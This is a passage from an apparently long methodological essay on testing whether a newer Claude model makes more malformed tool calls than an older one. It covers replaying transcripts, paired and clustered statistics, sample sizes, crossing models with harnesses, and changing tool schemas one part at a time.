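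The tester should define what counts as an error before running any tests. For Pi, the main error is an entry in the `edits` list with a key that the schema doesn't declare. The tester should separately count broken JSON, other schema violations, valid calls whose old text doesn't match the file, and replies with no edit call. The last count helps identify a model that avoids the edit tool.

Schema violations and wrong values need to be counted separately because a remedy that reduces one may barely affect the other. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on tools with rewritten argument schemas, for example with flat arguments nested inside an object. A method that made the models attend more closely to the current schema cut schema violations by about 9 percentage points but wrong values by less than 1.

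### Step 2: Replay the same transcripts to both models

The tester cuts each saved session just before a multi-line edit and sends both models the same history, system prompt and tool definitions. The test uses only the first edit call in each reply, since an error there could affect later calls. A program saves the call exactly as the API returns it and checks it against the schema before any harness can repair it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar measure, the "schema compliance rate", the share of outputs that parse without the harness's help.

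To estimate how common the fault is, the tester needs more sessions than the one in Baudis's transcript, and should choose them without regard to whether they contain errors. One source is the 282 sessions with Opus 5 in Pi that Li and colleagues released. Neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.8 wrote them, so neither model has the advantage of continuing its own work. The tester should remove old thinking blocks from every history, because the two models might not receive them in the same form.

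It is worth checking the test before comparing the models. Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model and should find no difference. If two batches from Opus 4.5 differ by 5 points, a 5-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 is weak evidence of a regression. Kaplan also creates changes of known size by fine-tuning models on measured amounts of harmful advice. An outsider can't fine-tune Claude this way, but can add a known number of malformed calls to the log and check that the counting program finds them all.

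### Step 3: Establish that there is a difference

If each model continues each transcript once, McNemar's test is a natural choice. It uses only the transcripts on which one model succeeds and the other fails. If the models are equally reliable, each of these failures is equally likely to come from either model, so a very uneven split is evidence of a real difference.

Some large ratios are weak evidence by this test. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a sixfold difference for Opus 4.5 on the benchmark SWE-Bench Mobile, where the model scored 2% in OpenCode and 12% in Cursor on 50 tasks. If each task counts once, it solved one task in OpenCode and six in Cursor. Even if Cursor's six include the one solved in OpenCode, five tasks were solved only in Cursor and none only in OpenCode, and chance alone produces a split that uneven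 about 6% of the time.

Repeated replays need a different method, because ten replays of one transcript are not ten independent sessions. Suppose a tester replays each of 40 transcripts ten times to each model, and Opus 4.5 makes 6 invalid calls out of 400 while Opus 4.8 makes 48 (invented figures). If all the calls were independent, the gap of 10.5 percentage points would be about six standard errors. But most of the 48 errors might come from a few transcripts. Suppose Opus 4.8 does worse on 12 transcripts, Opus 4.5 does worse on 2, and the models tie on 26. A sign test, which applies the coin-toss reasoning to the 14 transcripts that differ, gives a *p*-value of 0.013. This is still evidence of a regression, but much weaker evidence than a gap of six standard errors would be.

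The sign test ignores the size of each difference. To estimate the size, the tester can repeatedly resample whole transcripts and see how much the average difference varies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for comparisons that are both paired and clustered. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers free software for paired tests and for resampling clusters.

Clustering can change the conclusion of an experiment. When Lewis shortened old tool results and the number of solved tasks rose from 43 to 72, a task-by-task McNemar test gave a *p*-value below 0.0001. Tasks from the same software project have a lot in common, so Lewis also averaged the results by project and corrected for six tests. The increase was then no longer significant. SWE-bench Verified draws on only a dozen projects, so a project-level test has little power and the gain may still be real.

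The *p*-value of 0.013 in the invented example is valid only if the tester chose which error to test in advance. Someone who examines 12 behaviours and reports the worst needs to correct for the number of tests. Holm's method compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/12, or about 0.004, the next with 0.05/11, and so on until one fails. The invented result would fail the first comparison, because 0.013 is above 0.004. When Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models and corrected for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. A tester who finds a suspicious behaviour by searching can also test that behaviour alone on new transcripts.

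To find out which release introduced the error, the tester would have to compare Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a single statistical model for this that accounts for shared questions and clusters. When only two releases are compared, it gives the same result as the paired and clustered formulas.

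The number of trials depends mainly on the size of the difference. For true error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with average *p̄*, a standard formula for the number of independent trials per model is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level:

| Older model's error rate | Newer model's error rate | Independent trials per model |
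|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 47 |
| 2% | 10% | 138 |
| 1% | 5% | 285 |
| 5% | 7% | about 2,200 |

Confirming an error as common as the one in Baudis's session therefore takes far fewer trials than confirming a rise from 5% to 7%. The formula slightly underestimates the number of trials needed in the first row, because an older model with a 2% error rate would make only about one error in 47 trials, and an exact test needs somewhat more trials when errors are that rare.

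A test needs more replays when results from the same transcript are correlated. If each transcript has *m* replays and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, the effective number of trials is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For example, if each transcript has ten replays and the correlation is 0.3, 400 replays are equivalent to about 108 independent trials. For the same total number of replays, using more transcripts with fewer replays each gives a more precise estimate.

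A tester who finds no difference should report how large a difference the test could have missed.

### Step 4: Cross both models with several harnesses

After confirming the difference in Pi, the tester runs both models in Claude Code, another established harness such as OpenCode, and a harness written for the test. Zhang and colleagues regard two models in two harnesses as the minimum, with the same tasks, environment, scoring, API settings and stopping rules. The tester can then calculate the version-by-harness interaction.

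For Claude Code, the tester needs a program between the client and Anthropic's API that records each call before the client discards any stray keys. The tester also needs to rewrite the earlier edits in a Pi transcript from Pi's format into Claude Code's, because otherwise they will give the model examples of the wrong schema.

The tester can then separate the schema's effect from other causes by adding Pi's edit tool to Claude Code through MCP and giving Pi a copy of Claude Code's flat edit tool. If the stray keys appear when Claude Code uses Pi's tool, the tool's schema or description is probably responsible. If they appear in Pi with either tool, the cause is more likely to be Pi's system prompt or another part of the harness.

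The new harness matters because it is the only one the tester can be sure was absent from training. It can be very simple. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared four models in Codex, OpenHands and Pi with the same models in mini-SWE-agent, a simpler harness, on 58 chains of coding tasks. The models did significantly worse in the fuller harness in five of the twelve comparisons, and significantly better in none.

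The same experiment shows why two harnesses may not be enough. The model GLM-5.3-Flash broke existing tests in 36–62% of chains in the three fuller harnesses but in only 26% in mini-SWE-agent. Testing it only in mini-SWE-agent would have made it look much more careful. Because the rate depended heavily on the harness, it is better described as an interaction between model and harness, although *Built on Broken Assumptions* treats it as a property of the model.

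### Step 5: Change one part of the tool at a time

If habits from Claude Code cause the stray keys, the error rate should depend on how closely Pi's tool resembles Claude Code's. But Pi's tool also requires the model to write code inside nested JSON, which may be hard whatever the model's training. The changes below help to separate these explanations:

| Part | Change | If habits from Claude Code are the cause | If nested JSON is the cause |
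|---|---|---|---|
| Argument names | Use Claude Code's names | Fewer errors | No change |
| Nesting | Allow one flat edit per call | Fewer errors | Fewer errors |
| Optional fields | Add an optional `replaceAll` field | The model uses this field instead of inventing keys | Little change |
| System prompt | Make it resemble Claude Code's | More errors, if the prompt strengthens the habit | No change |
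| Error messages | List the permitted keys after a failure | Fewer repeated errors | Fewer repeated errors |

The optional `replaceAll` field directly tests Ronacher's suggestion that Opus has learned to expect one more field after the two texts. If the suggestion is right, the model should use `replaceAll` in most cases where it would otherwise have invented a key. If it uses `replaceAll` and still adds `notes` or `cost`, the suggestion is probably wrong.

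Changing the error messages can show how much of the error rate comes from the model repeating its own mistakes. It can't distinguish general capability loss from optimisation for one environment, because the model sees the messages only after it has failed. Flattening the list can't distinguish them either, unless the tester also tries a flat format with unfamiliar names.

In *The Minutiae of Tool-calling*, Bölük (2026) argues that nested JSON is the cause and that reliability falls as nesting increases. Bölük had models play a game of guessing a door code through five different interfaces. The results only weakly support the claim about nesting. Opus won nine of ten games with a nested list and all ten with an emoji-based format, and it lost the one game by replying without a tool call, not by writing faulty JSON.

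Comparing Opus 4.8 with the older model is a better check. If both models make more errors as nesting increases, and by a similar factor, the format is hard for both and can't by itself explain a regression. If only Opus 4.8 does, something changed between the versions, either in training or in how Anthropic encodes tool calls.

The test also needs argument names that range from familiar to meaningless. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) replaced the names of tools and actions first with synonyms, such as "find" for "search", and then with tokens such as "z1" and "z2", while keeping the tasks and underlying software the same. A model that understands the tools should still work with synonyms, while one that has memorised particular names may not. For Pi, the tester could use Claude Code's `old_string`, then Pi's `oldText`, then a name such as `z1`, with a clear description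 each time.

Errors may not rise smoothly along such a scale. *AgentPerturb* (2026) made 67 changes to the tools of one model, Hunyuan-3-High. The changes affected anything from single fields to whole tools. Replacing a tool's description lowered the success rate most, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by only about 5 points. The model can work around a missing tool because the failure is obvious, but a false description raises no error. A steady rise in errors as schemas differ more from Claude Code's would support the adaptation explanation, but an uneven pattern wouldn't rule it out.

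The description and the schema also have to match after every change. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026), one of the three disturbances was a description whose examples still used old field names. If the tester renames `oldText` in the schema but leaves the old name in an example, the model gets conflicting instructions, and its errors no longer measure how familiar it is with the schema.

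### Step 6: Test unrelated tools

If Opus 4.8 has become generally worse at following schemas, it should also add stray keys to tool calls unrelated to editing. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) offers 40 suitable tools that run locally and always return the same result for the same input. One calculates a route from an origin, a destination and a means of travel.

Calls this short may be too easy for the models to get wrong, so the tester should also build an unrelated tool that requires the same kind of input as Pi's. It might send several emails at once, using a list whose entries contain only a subject and a long body. If Opus 4.8 adds a `priority` field after a long session and Opus 4.5 doesn't, the fault extends beyond editing.

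Asking both models to write the same list as JSON in an ordinary reply instead of a tool call would remove the effect of Anthropic's encoding. If the stray keys remain, the encoding can't be the only cause.

The tester should report the results for each tool separately. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, even though two of the seven clearly did.

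### From results to explanations

Several result patterns fit more than one explanation:

| Result | Best explanation | Another that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model worse in every harness and on unrelated tools | Capability loss | A serving fault, or less thinking by default |
| Newer model worse in Pi and the new harness but not in Claude Code's raw output, with fewer errors as the schema approaches Claude Code's | Harness-specific adaptation | A coincidence of several smaller causes |
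| As many stray keys in Claude Code's raw output as in Pi | A general tendency that Claude Code hides | The same tendency, learned because a forgiving harness never penalised it |
| Newer model worse with any long text inside a list, but not with flat arguments | Weaker handling of nested JSON | A change in how the developer encodes tool calls |
| Newer model worse everywhere, and much worse outside Claude Code | Capability loss combined with adaptation | Capability loss alone, made worse by harder formats |
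| Newer model worse in Pi but not in the new harness with Pi's edit tool | Another part of Pi, such as its prompt | A difference between the two harnesses' histories |
| Newer model better everywhere, but less so outside Claude Code | Adaptation without a regression | Third-party harnesses that suit the older model |
| Difference disappears with new transcripts | Chance or selection | A fault that the provider has since fixed |

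Some of these pairs are easy to separate. Testing through a second provider can reveal a serving fault, and using equal thinking settings can rule out a difference in thinking. The explanations in the third row are harder to separate because they predict the same behaviour in every harness and differ only in how the model acquired it. Tests of finished models can't show how the behaviour was acquired, although a recovery test may show whether the newer model can still follow the schema reliably.

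### Objections

The most serious objection is that outsiders don't know which harnesses a developer used in training. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* reports that the developers of Kimi K3 varied the harness configuration during training. If Anthropic did the same, a small interaction between established harnesses wouldn't rule out adaptation unless the new harness gave the same result.

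The new harness may also be bad. If it hinders both models equally, the comparison is still fair, because the test measures the change between them. But if it is so poor that both models nearly always fail, the test can't show a difference. Lewis checked for this by running GPT-5.5 on 500 tasks in both a new harness and mini-SWE-agent. The outcome was the same in both for 87.6% of the tasks. A tester could make the same check and also run an older and a newer model from another developer. If those models show no drop in the new harness, Opus 4.8's drop is harder to blame on the harness alone.

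A public test can also end up in training data. To avoid this, testers can publish the recipe for generating tests and keep the individual tests private. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did something similar with code in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*. They wrote a program that randomly rewrites a software project without changing what it does, then ran each agent repeatedly on the original and the variants to separate the effect of the rewriting from ordinary variation. A similar program could produce edit tools with random names and structures. A developer could still train on the recipe, but a model that learned to handle arbitrary schemas would have the ability the test is meant to measure.

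One new harness may not be representative. In the same study, Qwen 3.6-27B was among the models least affected by rewritten code in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, but the most affected in OpenCode. Two or three new harnesses with different designs would be safer than one.

Cost limits testing for small effects. Testing two models in four harnesses takes 376 calls at 47 calls per combination, but 17,704 at 2,213 per combination. Detecting an interaction takes about twice as many calls per combination as detecting a simple difference of the same size. Full coding tasks cost more per trial but can still be affordable. Zhang and colleagues spent $216 to run three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks. Yao and colleagues used a much larger grid and ran each combination only once because of the cost.

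### What developers could test and disclose

Anthropic could test this more directly by replaying the same transcripts to versions of the model saved just before and just after its training in a harness. If the stray keys appear only in the later version, that stage of training introduced them. But the stage also brings new tasks and rewards, so the harness might not be responsible. To isolate the harness's effect, the company could train one copy in a forgiving harness and another, on the same tasks, in a strict one. A third copy, trained without harness sessions, would show whether harness training matters.

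Each comparison would need several training runs. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, scores varied more across three random seeds than between the two training methods. Repeating the full training of a large model would be very expensive, but a developer could repeat only the last stage or use a smaller model.

Publishing existing information would take less work. Developers could name the harnesses they used in training, announce changes to how tool calls are encoded, and report how often each new model produces malformed calls before repair. Anthropic may already have some of this data, because Ronacher found that Claude Code sends the company a report when tool-call markup leaks into visible text.

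Proposals from 2026 mostly concern the harness in which a model is tested. Zhang and colleagues ask that every benchmark submission include a Harness Card. The card would list, among much else, the tools, the style of their schemas, the error message format, the retry rules and any validation of the model's output. A reader could then see whether a harness rejects stray keys or discards them. They support the proposal partly with an experiment in which the variance in scores between harnesses was nearly eight times that between models. But they deliberately chose three models with similar scores and three harnesses with very different features, so the ratio doesn't apply to harnesses in general.

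Current practice falls well short of these proposals. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of its runs or a permanent identifier for the exact software environment. One person scored all the papers, so the averages are rough, but the omissions are easy to verify.

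Gertler and colleagues want a record that describes eight parts of a harness at each release and identifies which may change. For every run, it would also include the starting configuration, any important changes and the final state. They note that companies may regard some of these details as trade secrets, and that existing laws require some documentation but no common record of this kind. They expect leaderboards and large buyers to have the most influence, because they can make disclosure a condition of listing or purchase.

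A record like this would have made the Pi case easier to investigate, because it would have shown which edit schema and decoding mode each user had. But none of these three proposals would have developers report which harnesses they used in training, which is what an outside tester most needs to know to distinguish adaptation from other causes.
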